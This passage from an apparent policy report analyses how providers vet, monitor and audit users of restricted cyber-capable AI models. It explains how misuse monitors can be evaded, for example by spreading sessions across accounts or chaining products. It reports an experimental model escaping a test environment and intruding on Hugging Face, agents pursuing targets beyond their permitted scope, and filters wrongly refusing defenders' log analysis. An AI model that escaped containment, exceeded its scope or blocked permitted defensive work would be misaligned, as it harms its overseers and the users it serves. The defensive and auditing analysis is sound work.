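Most of OpenAI's conditions make it harder for anyone but the approved user to use the account. In August the company announced that individual members would need a hardware security key from 1 September, with existing members given until 1 October. The key is a physical device holding a secret that nobody can copy. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager does not qualify. A thief who tricks someone into typing a password on a fake page still cannot log in without the device. Recovering an account involves a 48-hour wait, which gives the owner some time to notice an impostor.

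Organisations with Red access must route all logins through a single company sign-on system, so that disabling an employee's account there also ends their access to the model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it rates "Critical" for hacking ability, to selected Red customers on 5 November. By default, the model accepts automated requests only from network addresses registered in advance. When OpenAI first required protection against phishing in May, organisations could instead declare that their own sign-on system provided it. The steward should ask for evidence to support such self-reports.

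Approved users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not resell access or build it into products for customers. The special access is off by default, and an administrator has to switch it on for particular people or projects. In a company with thousands of staff, an intruder who takes over a random employee's account will therefore probably not find the restricted abilities there.

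Security consultancies need an exception because their job is to work on other companies' systems. Under OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, the consultancy keeps the access and does not pass it to its clients. Depending on the work, the safeguards can include a defined testing scope, logging and human oversight. The hypothetical steward would want its 50 members to put the scope in writing before the work begins, so that an investigator who later finds a member probing someone else's network can check whether the session was within scope.

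### Tying outputs to credentials

Daybreak assigns people to tiers and then largely relies on the model to judge each request. Wybitul proposes finer control, requiring a specific credential for each category of sensitive output. The provider sorts knowledge into categories with help from experts in the field. In Wybitul's biology example, basic facts stay open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. The system classifies each answer as the model generates it. If the answer is in a restricted category and the user lacks the credential, the system can refuse, or keep closer records and review the answer before releasing it.

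Wybitul's scheme is aimed partly at people who split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. An ordinary filter passes each question because none is alarming alone. Under the scheme, the system refuses all questions in a restricted category by default, so clever wording doesn't help and the attacker has to get a credential.

Identity checks cost less than $2 per user, and the burden on the public looks small, since Wybitul estimated from a million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude that only 0.85% concerned the relevant biology. How to restrict access technically is less settled. Training a separate model for every category would be impractical. Wybitul favours confining each category of knowledge to its own module inside one model, but this method remains theoretical. A filter on the model's output would work today, but attackers can hide things from it if it is less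 capable than the model.

Wybitul's title says that access controls "will solve" the dual-use problem. They would certainly work better than guessing a stranger's intentions from the wording of a question, but a verified user who turns malicious still has a valid credential. A biosafety certificate is evidence that a scientist can handle dangerous material responsibly, and it stays in force if the scientist develops a grudge. Wybitul expects identity checks to serve mainly as a deterrent and as a trail for investigators, but they won't deter someone who expects to escape arrest or doesn't care about it. That person can use the credential until somebody notices. Access categories would still limit some of the damage, because a credential for one field would not give access to another.

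Credential theft is worse for the scheme because the system accepts the stolen credential and releases the answer, and the audit trail then points to the victim. This also weakens the deterrent for the thief. Hardware keys make such theft much rarer, but an intruder who controls a computer where the owner is already logged in may not need the key.

The 0.85% estimate also doesn't apply to a network of specialists. Nearly every session at the hypothetical steward would fall into the restricted category, because members join to find software flaws, and nearly every user would hold the credential. The check would therefore pass the 100 misuse sessions along with the legitimate ones, and the steward could distinguish admitted users only by their behaviour.

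### Monitoring sessions

Suppose the steward runs a monitor over all 1,048,576 sessions a month. It catches 90% of misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest sessions, which sounds excellent. (How the steward could know these rates is a separate problem.) Of the 100 misuse sessions it flags 90. Of the 1,048,476 honest sessions it flags about 1,048. The share of flags that are real is therefore

90 / (90 + 1,048) ≈ 7.9%

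More than nine out of ten flags point at an honest user. The monitor is not faulty. Honest sessions outnumber misuse by more than 10,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate among them produces more flags than all the misuse. Changing the assumptions one at a time shows what matters most:

| Assumption | Real flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 90 | 1,048 | 7.9% |
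| Monitor catches all misuse | 100 | 1,048 | 8.7% |
| False-alarm rate halves to 0.05% | 90 | 524 | 14.7% |
| False-alarm rate rises to 0.5% | 90 | 5,242 | 1.7% |
| Better vetting leaves only 10 misuse sessions | 9 | 1,048 | 0.9% |

Halving the false alarms nearly doubles the odds that a flag is real, while a perfect catch rate barely improves them. The 0.5% row is realistic, since Wybitul cites about that rate of wrongful refusals for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers filter. The last row shows a problem for careful stewards, because better vetting makes real flags rarer, which tempts bored reviewers to dismiss every flag.

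If a reviewer needs half an hour per flag, the 1,138 flags take 569 hours a month, or about four full-time people at 140 hours each. They would spend 524 of those hours on honest sessions. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the steward would need about 19 people. The steward could reduce the work by running a second, slower check on the flagged sessions. If that check kept 90% of the real flags among the 1,138 and discarded 95% of the false ones, 81 real and 52 false flags would remain, and one person could review them in two weeks. The second check would miss nine malicious sessions, in addition to the ten that the monitor missed. The gain also assumes that the second check makes different mistakes from the first, which may not hold because some honest work, such as writing a test attack, looks malicious to almost any monitor.

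The 1,048 false alarms come to about 21 per member per month, or roughly one per working day. This is tolerable if a flag only sends a session to a reviewer. If the monitor blocks flagged sessions, each member loses a piece of work nearly every day, and if it suspends accounts automatically, it will shut out nearly every member within a week.

Counting flags by member helps catch some attackers. If one malicious employee runs all 100 sessions, that member collects about 111 flags in a month, while the others collect about 21 each. Chance would normally move a member's total by only about five, so the steward should notice the excess even if each flag looks innocent. If an intruder instead spreads the sessions over all 50 members, each gets only about two extra flags, which is within normal variation. The steward then has to look for targets or unusual tools that different members' sessions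 share.

Monitoring use requires access to users' sessions, which some customers don't want to give. Businesses with confidential data often negotiate zero data retention, meaning the provider doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. In April OpenAI warned that it might limit these arrangements for its more permissive models, along with access through other companies' platforms, where it can see less about who is using the model and why. Customers who want GPT-6 Cyber without data retention now generally have to set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing.

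Users also worry about how else the steward uses the records. In late October OpenAI told Daybreak Blue members that it would use sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. This angered security researchers, who feared that their work would train a competitor. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, reports that the company then clarified that members could still opt out of training, but that it would use the data to prevent abuse. A steward would do better to separate training from abuse prevention in its conditions from the start, because defenders who don't trust it with their sessions may take their work to a model that nobody monitors.

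### Investigating, suspending and expelling

An investigator reviewing a flagged session has to decide whether the user is honest and doing alarming but authorised work, the user is malicious, someone else is using the account, or the model went beyond its instructions on its own. In one OpenAI test, which offered agents a target outside their permitted scope, GPT-5.6 Cyber pursued the target in 5.51% of runs without special safety instructions, and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. No person misused the model in those runs, but they could look like an attack to a monitor.

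The member's written scope is the quickest evidence to check. If the session stayed within it, the investigator can usually close the case. Otherwise, the investigator should next call someone at the member organisation who did not run the session. OpenAI's onboarding guide tells organisations to name both a person who runs the first workflow and a person who reviews it, so the investigator can call the reviewer. The steward should secure the session records before that call, in case the reviewer is involved.

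Responses can become stricter as evidence of misuse grows. Wybitul suggests extra logging for doubtful cases and tighter restrictions for repeat violations. OpenAI sometimes limits access temporarily or passes a request to a fallback model, which lets an honest user continue with reduced help. If an account may have been stolen, it makes sense to suspend it before investigating, since the real owner loses little by logging in again. If an employee is suspected of acting maliciously, the member may prefer to observe them quietly for a day, and the steward then has to judge how much harm they could do in that time.

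OpenAI withdraws access automatically when a member's security lapses. An individual who switches off the advanced security settings or no longer has a qualifying key can lose approval, and must then repeat the identity check with no guarantee of being approved again. Such rules are easy to enforce because they don't require accusing anyone of misuse, whereas expelling a paying organisation for misuse takes judgement and loses revenue. An outsider judging whether a steward is serious should therefore ask how many such expulsions it has made. In November OpenAI put its membership at "thousands" of professionals, as it had in April, so outsiders cannot tell from this how many had joined or left.

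Withdrawing access to a hosted model is quick. Changes to Daybreak's settings take effect within about 15 minutes. However, old permissions can remain active if a member has moved between accounts and nobody has removed the previous set-up. OpenAI's guide tells customers to treat a corrected set-up as not ready until the removal is confirmed. Withdrawing access also doesn't take back what the user has already obtained. An expelled intruder still has the flaws that the model found, so the steward also has to warn the owners of the affected software.

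### Outsiders in Mythos Preview

On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a small unauthorized group began using the model through an Anthropic contractor's environment. The group still had access when Bloomberg reported this two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence of effects on its core systems or beyond the contractor's environment, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). The group said it acted out of curiosity and reportedly ran no cyberattacks.

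Anthropic failed in setting the conditions for its own suppliers. A contractor's environment could reach the model and had weaker controls than Anthropic's own systems. The vetting of Glasswing partners wasn't at fault, since the people who gained access never applied. Monitoring also failed, because the group used the model regularly for two weeks. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", which suggests that it learned of the access from outside, although it may have known earlier.

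The evidence lay in who was using the model, so a better misuse monitor would probably not have helped. If the group did nothing harmful, even a monitor that caught all misuse would have had nothing to flag. A list of every environment that could reach Mythos Preview, including suppliers' environments, would have shown this way in before launch. After launch, a daily comparison of active sessions with named, approved users would have turned up sessions that belonged to no approved user. Both checks need records that identify the person behind each session, because a record that identifies only the contractor would show an apparently legitimate user.

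### A defender turned away

In the summer an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face's security team contained the intrusion and wanted help reading the logs. According to OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*, the team tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack code. The team finished the investigation with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

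The check on identity and purpose failed. The filters assessed the material but could not identify the people sending it as the victims. The refusal also did not improve safety in this case, because a model that anyone can download did the work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models, so Hugging Face's experience was not unusual.

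A wrongful refusal is harder for a steward to notice than a break-in. If the model refuses to read a defender's attack log, the steward's statistics count the refusal as a blocked attack, and the defender goes elsewhere. To find such cases, the steward would have to sample refusals, contact the people behind them, and record how many had legitimate requests and how long each waited for a human decision. Defenders can also gather evidence during a drill by sending their provider the logs of an old attack and seeing whether the model will read them.

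OpenAI introduced Daybreak Blue after the incident and lists incident response among its intended uses. It is only useful to companies that joined beforehand, since a team under attack can't wait for a business check. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology, proposes making exceptions for individual requests. A company would send proof that the logs came from its own systems and that an authorised team was analysing them, and the provider would relax its safeguards for that task alone. This would suit a company that has never enrolled, but an intruder who controls the victim's systems might also be able to prove that the logs came from them, so the provider would still need to know the team before the attack.

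## Setting the depth of an audit and choosing the auditor

Outsiders rely almost entirely on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own claims about how well they vet and monitor the users of their restricted models. An audit could test those claims, but how much to trust its result depends on how deeply the auditor looked and who paid for the audit.

### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues sort audits of leading AI companies into four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. The level measures how much confidence the auditor's conclusion deserves, whether or not it is favorable to the company, so a level 3 audit could show very convincingly that a company's safeguards are poor. The costs in the table are the paper's rough estimates.

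| Level | Duration | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Remote access to several versions of one system, and a little non-public information about it | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; basic failures of safeguards; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
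| 2, moderate | Months | A partial view of the model's internals, extensive internal documents, staff interviews, some continuous monitoring | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access to the model's internals and the right to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large undisclosed training runs; changes that undo earlier findings | Collusion between several parties; sabotaged monitoring; compromised hardware suppliers | Several million dollars a year |
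| 4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several separate audit teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs and copies with the safeguards removed | Entirely new ways of cheating; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

A level 1 auditor takes most of what the company says at face value. A level 2 auditor uses the company's documents as a guide but draws conclusions mainly from direct evidence, still assuming that the sampled areas are typical of the rest and that the company is not actively lying. Level 3 auditors assume only that their monitoring works and that at least one of them is honest and competent. Level 4 auditors assume that a well-funded company is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues borrowed the idea of level 4 from arms control, for uses such as checking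 an agreement between the United States and China. A level 4 audit would require things that auditors cannot yet get, including tamper-evident logs across a company's whole infrastructure.

In January 2026 the paper placed the best existing assessments at level 1. It recommended level 1 as a minimum for frontier systems and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Level 3 looked very difficult and level 4 infeasible at the time, though heavy investment might make both possible during 2027. Level 1 is a low bar, since some other industries would not count such a short engagement as an audit.

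The paper's lead author, Miles Brundage, runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which exists to promote this kind of audit. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, AVERI's funders include an AI insurance company and employees of leading AI companies. Several co-authors work for groups that evaluate models. These ties matter little for the paper's definitions, which readers can judge for themselves, but its estimates of cost and feasibility come from people who want more audits.

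### Matching the level to the claim

The hypothetical steward might make several claims about misuse that need different depths of audit. If it claims that its model refuses to attack systems the user has no permission to test, a level 1 audit could be enough. Testers can spend three weeks trying to get the model to attack such systems. If they fail, they could report that they found no way to do it in that time, which is a much weaker claim than that no way exists.

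A claim that every live account belongs to a vetted organisation needs a level 2 audit. A level 1 auditor would read the vetting policy and largely accept the steward's assurance that staff follow it. A level 2 auditor would check the accounts against the vetting files and interview the people who approved them. If staff skipped vetting for one of the 50 members, an auditor who picked ten files at random would have only a 20% chance of picking that member's file. With so few members, the auditor should read all 50 files.

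Claims that something does not exist are harder to confirm. To establish that no copy of the model runs without its safeguards, an auditor has to know about every copy, which requires level 3. If the steward might be hiding a copy, it requires level 4.

The claim "Nobody misused our model this year" is hard to audit because users hide their misuse from the steward, while the assurance levels deal mainly with mistakes and deception by the company. The steward doesn't know about its 100 misuse sessions, so it could open every file to a level 4 auditor and still be wrong. The auditor would have to search the sessions independently, and could at best estimate how many cases of misuse the monitor had missed. The steward would do better to make a narrower claim, for example that its monitor catches at least 90% of simulated misuse. A level 2 auditor could confirm that by repeating the steward's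 tests.

A level 2 audit would cost about $1 million, or $20,000 for each of the 50 members if they shared the bill. A level 1 audit would cost each member $6,000 to $12,000. Outsiders mostly want to know what this steward's staff actually do, and a level 1 auditor would mostly have to take that on trust, so the cheaper audit looks like poor value.

### Whether anyone has reached level 2

Probably no audit has reached level 2, at least for misuse. No auditor appears to have rated its own work at that level by early December 2026, and the closest candidates fall short on time, subject or both.

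One candidate is a pilot by METR, a non-profit that evaluates leading AI models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, so the pilot was much broader than a level 1 audit of a single system. However, the assessment window in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) ran for only four weeks, from 16 February to 16 March, and a level 2 audit takes months. METR was also studying misalignment, the risk that AI agents inside these companies might act against their developers' intentions, rather than what customers do with the models.

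METR's work at Anthropic has come closer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that the six-person team has company computers, office space and internal tools. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. In most respects this access meets or exceeds level 2, but by early December it had lasted less than two months.

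Anthropic also excludes three kinds of information: legally privileged material, details of its models' architecture, and customer data. Excluding customer data protects users' privacy and probably does little harm to a study of misalignment. But it would severely limit an audit of misuse controls, because customer data includes users' sessions, and an auditor who cannot read any of them cannot tell whether the monitor missed an attack. The arrangement for biological risk is even shallower. According to Infobae, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of evaluators, where groups carry out narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish.

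Other recent work fits level 1 better, though some of it goes deep. In two exercises this year, METR staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and then OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses at each company. The non-profit Redwood Research helped with the OpenAI exercise. Similar attacks on systems that monitor customers' sessions would be a good test of misuse controls.

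MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with safety prompts that Google could not see, while Google kept the model's weights hidden from AVERI. This is an impressive way to protect both parties' secrets, but the pilot covered only one small model, and AVERI gave its results to Google without publishing a safety score.

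OpenAI's new assessments are at an early stage. Besides Apollo Research's study, METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Another non-profit, Transluce, will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests, according to ITPro. Together, these assessments might eventually reach level 2 for misalignment. The announced plans don't include a test of how well OpenAI vets its Daybreak members.

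### Four ways to audit the wrong thing

An auditor can examine one part of a company carefully and describe it accurately, yet still mislead readers by treating that part as if it stood for the whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four versions, all of which could hide misuse at the hypothetical steward.

An audit of one version of a model can miss misuse of another. Suppose an auditor confirms that vetting is strict and the filters work on the steward's main flaw-finding model, but an engineering team has given one large member a preview version with the filters off. The audit report is accurate, but the misuse happens on the preview. Similarly, an audit of Mythos Preview limited to Anthropic's approved partners would have missed the contractor's environment that let outsiders in. The auditor should start by asking for a list of every version of the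 model and everyone who can access each one.

An audit's findings can become outdated when settings change. In March, the auditor confirms that the monitor catches 90% of misuse and raises 1,048 false alarms a month. In April, the steward's overworked reviewers make the monitor less sensitive. False alarms fall by half, but the catch rate drops to 60%, so the monitor now misses 40 of the 100 misuse sessions instead of ten. Members who read the report in May still see 90%. Brundage and colleagues recommend that an audit's conclusion name the settings it depends on and lapse when they change. Here, the report would state the monitor's sensitivity, and the steward would notify the auditor before changing it.

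Products that are safe on their own can be unsafe in combination. The steward's model, for example, will write a demonstration of a flaw for a user who is checking a repair, but it refuses to run the code against a live server. A separate automation tool will run any code its user supplies, but it cannot find flaws. Testers who examine each product separately reasonably pass both, yet a user with access to the two can have the model write an attack and the tool run it.

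Auditors have little practice looking for such combinations. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published work on audits of combined AI systems, found that more than 66% of the audits were only concepts or proposals. Many of the others relied on existing tests of the separate components.

**Weak security behind a strong interface.** A steward might require hardware keys and investigate every flag, but keep the model's weights on a server that dozens of contractors can reach with a password. A thief who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere with no vetting, filter or monitor. The stolen copy is as hard to recall as an open-weight model, and its misuse won't appear in the steward's records. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies. An auditor of misuse controls therefore needs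 to know how the steward stores the weights, even if another firm does the security testing.

### How much evaluators get to see

Audits often include tests of the model itself, which depend on what the company lets the testers do. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels to define "appropriate" more precisely.

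| | Access level 1 | Access level 2 | Access level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Black-box: testers send requests and read the answers | Grey-box: testers also see some internals, such as the probability of each word | White-box: testers see all the internals and can retrain the model |
| Information about it | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
| When it might suit | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk | A significant jump in ability | A step-change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |
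| Matching term in the EU code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |

The difference between the first two levels can matter a great deal for misuse. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 100 attempts. An answer that rare may still be dangerous, because attackers can keep trying. Testers with black-box access need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it, while testers with word probabilities can calculate how likely it is without waiting for it to appear.

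The time available limits what testers can do at any level. Charnock and colleagues mention that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers with more than 20 working days can design new tests, fix faulty ones and run them again. Longer tests may delay a release, so a company has a commercial reason to keep them short.

Deeper access also creates a risk of misuse. Evaluators often need a version of the model that refuses nothing, to find out what it could do if the safeguards failed, and a dishonest evaluator could use that version for a cyberattack. Attackers could also steal access from an honest evaluator. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which worked only for public models, and had later probed its public systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A steward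 should hold evaluators to the same login rules it sets for its members.

These access levels are easy to confuse with the assurance levels, which are also numbered from 1. Access levels cover tests of a model's abilities. White-box access would help an auditor establish that the steward's model is dangerous, but it would not show whether the steward's staff read their flags. To check that, the auditor needs access to the session records, the vetting files and the people who handle them.

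### What happens when a company pays its own auditor

The steward would normally also choose and pay the auditor. The best evidence on how this arrangement affects audits comes from factories in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state.

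Gujarat's High Court introduced compulsory audits for the most polluting plants in 1996. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm, whose staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution, and reported to the plant and the regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. A firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports risked losing their certification.

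Yet a plant could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors had evidently not taken them all. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it reviewed them mostly as a formality.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two regions. In each region, the researchers randomly put half the plants into a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system made four changes:

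- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency re-checked about one in five readings. Its staff arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- From the second year, an auditor's pay depended on accuracy, as measured by the re-checks.

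Late in the second year, the agency also re-checked a random sample of plants under the old system. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at all the plants.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant meeting a pollution limit. Many of these readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new system cut that share by 80%, to about 6%. Auditors under the new system also reported pollution readings 50% to 70% higher than those under the old one. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors.

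Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations under the new system, a modest improvement relative to the normal variation between plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties and so had the most to lose from an honest report.

Because the researchers introduced all four changes together, they could not separate their effects, though evidence from the second year suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped. The researchers also caution that the results may not hold in other industries. The most useful finding for designing AI audits may be that the old rules on certification, workload limits, compulsory rotation and loss of licence did not produce honest reports while the plant still chose and paid the auditor.

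### What could carry over to AI

Central payment looks like the easiest feature to copy. The six companies that signed the White House accord in September could each pay a fixed sum into a fund that hires the auditors. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warn in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that many of the organisations doing this work are small and so can easily become dependent on the companies they assess.

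An AI auditor depends on the company for access as well as money. Anyone with the right equipment can measure what comes out of a factory's pipe, but an AI auditor needs the company to open its systems and let its staff talk. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors may soften their findings to keep that access, even if their fee is safe. Staff may also be wary of talking to auditors. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn, and two of them believe it was because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, the dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking. The auditor's right to information therefore needs to be in a contract that the company cannot end early because it dislikes the findings.

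Random assignment is harder because it needs a reasonable number of candidates. Gujarat had plenty of certified firms, while CNBC describes only a handful of small groups evaluating leading AI models. Some would lack the expertise for a particular audit, and others would already have worked for the company. An outside body could still choose among the groups that are qualified and free of conflicts, even if only two remain. Brundage and colleagues suggest widening the pool by letting a large professional firm lead an audit and hire specialists for the technical parts. Anthropic already uses the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator.

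Re-checks would matter more if there were only one plausible auditor. They suit findings that a second team can reproduce, such as whether an account has a vetting file or how many simulated attacks a monitor catches, but work less well for judgements about, say, a company's safety culture. The second team would also need to test the same version of the system, since an AI company could change its settings in the two weeks that Gujarat's re-checkers usually took. If costs are proportional to the number of tests, re-checking a fifth of a $1 million audit would add about $200,000.

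Auditors could be paid for accuracy on questions where their answers can be re-checked. Extending this to the whole audit would be a mistake, because it would give auditors a reason to avoid questions whose answers are hard to check.

### The White House accord

The one-page accord that President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI signed on 29 September 2026 describes four layers of control. Each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks whether they work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the document isn't legally binding and provides for no penalties or supervising agency. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Trump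 called it "morally binding".

On 3 December the administration and the companies agreed on a schedule, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by then to review compliance.

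This improves on leaving audits to each company's discretion, but the most important choices remain with the companies. The accord does not name auditors or set up a way to accredit them, so each company picks its own, as the plants did in Gujarat. Other industries have rules for who can audit. In American aviation, for example, outside auditors must complete training in a recognised quality standard, as *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* explains. For AI, Brundage and colleagues suggest a body like the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies, which could certify auditors, inspect their work and revoke their credentials.

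Government accreditation might shrink the already small field of auditors. According to Eastland, Trump administration officials have distrusted the groups best suited to auditing because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI development. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

Mondaq notes that the accord sets no technical standards for what an auditor must test. Its first layer lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, which are the main areas of misuse. But the December commitments focus on models that get into computer systems in unexpected ways, which is a misalignment problem. A company could therefore meet the deadline by hiring an auditor to study its AI agents, without anyone examining who its customers are.

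The published commitments also don't require anyone outside the company to see the auditor's findings, which go to the board committee, so each company can negotiate its own terms. Anthropic has agreed that it cannot veto METR's publications, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. Apollo's terms leave OpenAI more room to withhold information. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that, without uniform rules, evaluators face a lopsided balance of power and possible conflicts of interest.

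Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks METR's team at Anthropic is too small, saying that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects that six people with an employee's access will also get an employee's volume of documents and spend most of their time keeping up. Anthropic had compared METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, and Krell replied that those banks get whole teams. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, welcomed the same arrangement as "the best news I've seen all week". Both comments appeared in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, and both men work for firms that stand to gain if AI companies buy more outside testing. Krell's point about volume is still sound, because six people can't audit what they have no time to read.

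The order of the deadlines is also a problem, because a company that hires its auditor in December will agree on the audit's scope at least a month before its minimum standards for controls are due. The contract should let the auditor widen the scope once those standards exist. Otherwise the first audits under the accord may cover only what each company found convenient to offer.

### Rules for an independent auditor

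AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, already fills part of the gap by setting minimum conditions for outside evaluations of leading AI models. As Brundage and colleagues describe it, an evaluator's payment must not depend on the results, and evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company. They choose their own methods and do not merely confirm the company's. They must also state who they are, what they examined, and any limits the company put on their access or on publication. Charnock and colleagues add that the standard requires enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluator is testing.

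These rules would prevent the crudest abuses, such as a bonus for a clean report. But a duty to disclose financial dependence implies that some dependence is acceptable, and disclosure alone is unlikely to be enough. In Gujarat, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all knew who paid for the audits, and all agreed that the results were unreliable.

Brundage and colleagues want to go further. They propose that lead auditors hold no shares in the company they audit, that people moving between AI companies and audit firms observe a waiting period, and that audit firms keep their audits separate from any consulting. They accept that exceptions may be necessary because so few people have the skills, and suggest that a recent employee of an AI company could take on a narrow technical task without leading the audit. At level 3 and above, someone other than the auditee would have to fund the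 audit.

Limits on income from any one client may not work for AI. In other fields, auditors typically come under suspicion when one client provides 10% or 15% of their fees. An audit firm that worked only for the six signatories of the accord and charged them equally would get almost 17% of its income from each, exceeding both limits. It would need at least ten equal clients to get down to 10%. Firms could add clients outside the leading AI companies, or regulators could raise the limit, though raising it would weaken the protection.

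*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades an audit separately on who carries it out, the technical base it runs on and the evidence behind it, and the lowest of the three grades becomes the grade of the whole audit. Better evidence therefore cannot make up for an auditor who depends on the company being audited. Among auditors, a company reviewing itself ranks lowest, followed by a second team in the same company, an outside firm that the company pays, and finally a third party such as a regulator or insurer. The lowest-grade rule seems right for claims that an auditor might be tempted to misstate, but for a simple check, such as matching accounts to vetting files, a paid auditor with a complete set of records could be quite convincing.

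The hypothetical steward could reach the top grade without waiting for a law. Its 50 members could pay $20,000 each into a fund and have an insurer or another outside body choose the auditor. The members should not choose the auditor themselves, because the 100 misuse sessions may have come from one of them.

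## Gathering and testing evidence of misuse controls

The auditor hired by the members' fund starts with the steward's claims about itself. For each claim, the auditor needs a record that would look different if the claim were false, and has to know who made that record. Engineers call a structured argument from evidence to a claim a safety case. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an example for misuse safeguards in May 2025.

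### From claims to records

The table lists the steward's main claims and the records relevant to them. It would work equally well for auditing OpenAI's or Anthropic's trusted access programme.

| Claim | Record | Who creates it | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only vetted organisations have accounts | Admission files | The steward's reviewers, with an identity-checking firm | Someone checked this applicant on this date, using these documents | Whether the person now logging in is the one they checked; accounts with no file |
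| We know what members do with the model | Session logs | The steward's servers, automatically | What an account sent and what the model answered | Who was at the keyboard; sessions that never reached the log; what the user did next |
| We watch for misuse | Monitor decisions | The monitoring software | Which sessions it flagged and which it passed | The misuse it passed |
| A person checks every flag | Human overrides | The reviewers who confirm or clear flags | Who decided, how fast, and how often they overruled the monitor | Whether they were right |
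| We remove people who misuse the model | Expulsions | The staff who manage accounts | Access ended on a given date for a stated reason | People the steward should have expelled but did not; what an expelled user took away |
| We report harm | Incident reports | Staff, members, victims or outside researchers | At least these incidents happened | Incidents that nobody noticed or traced to the model |
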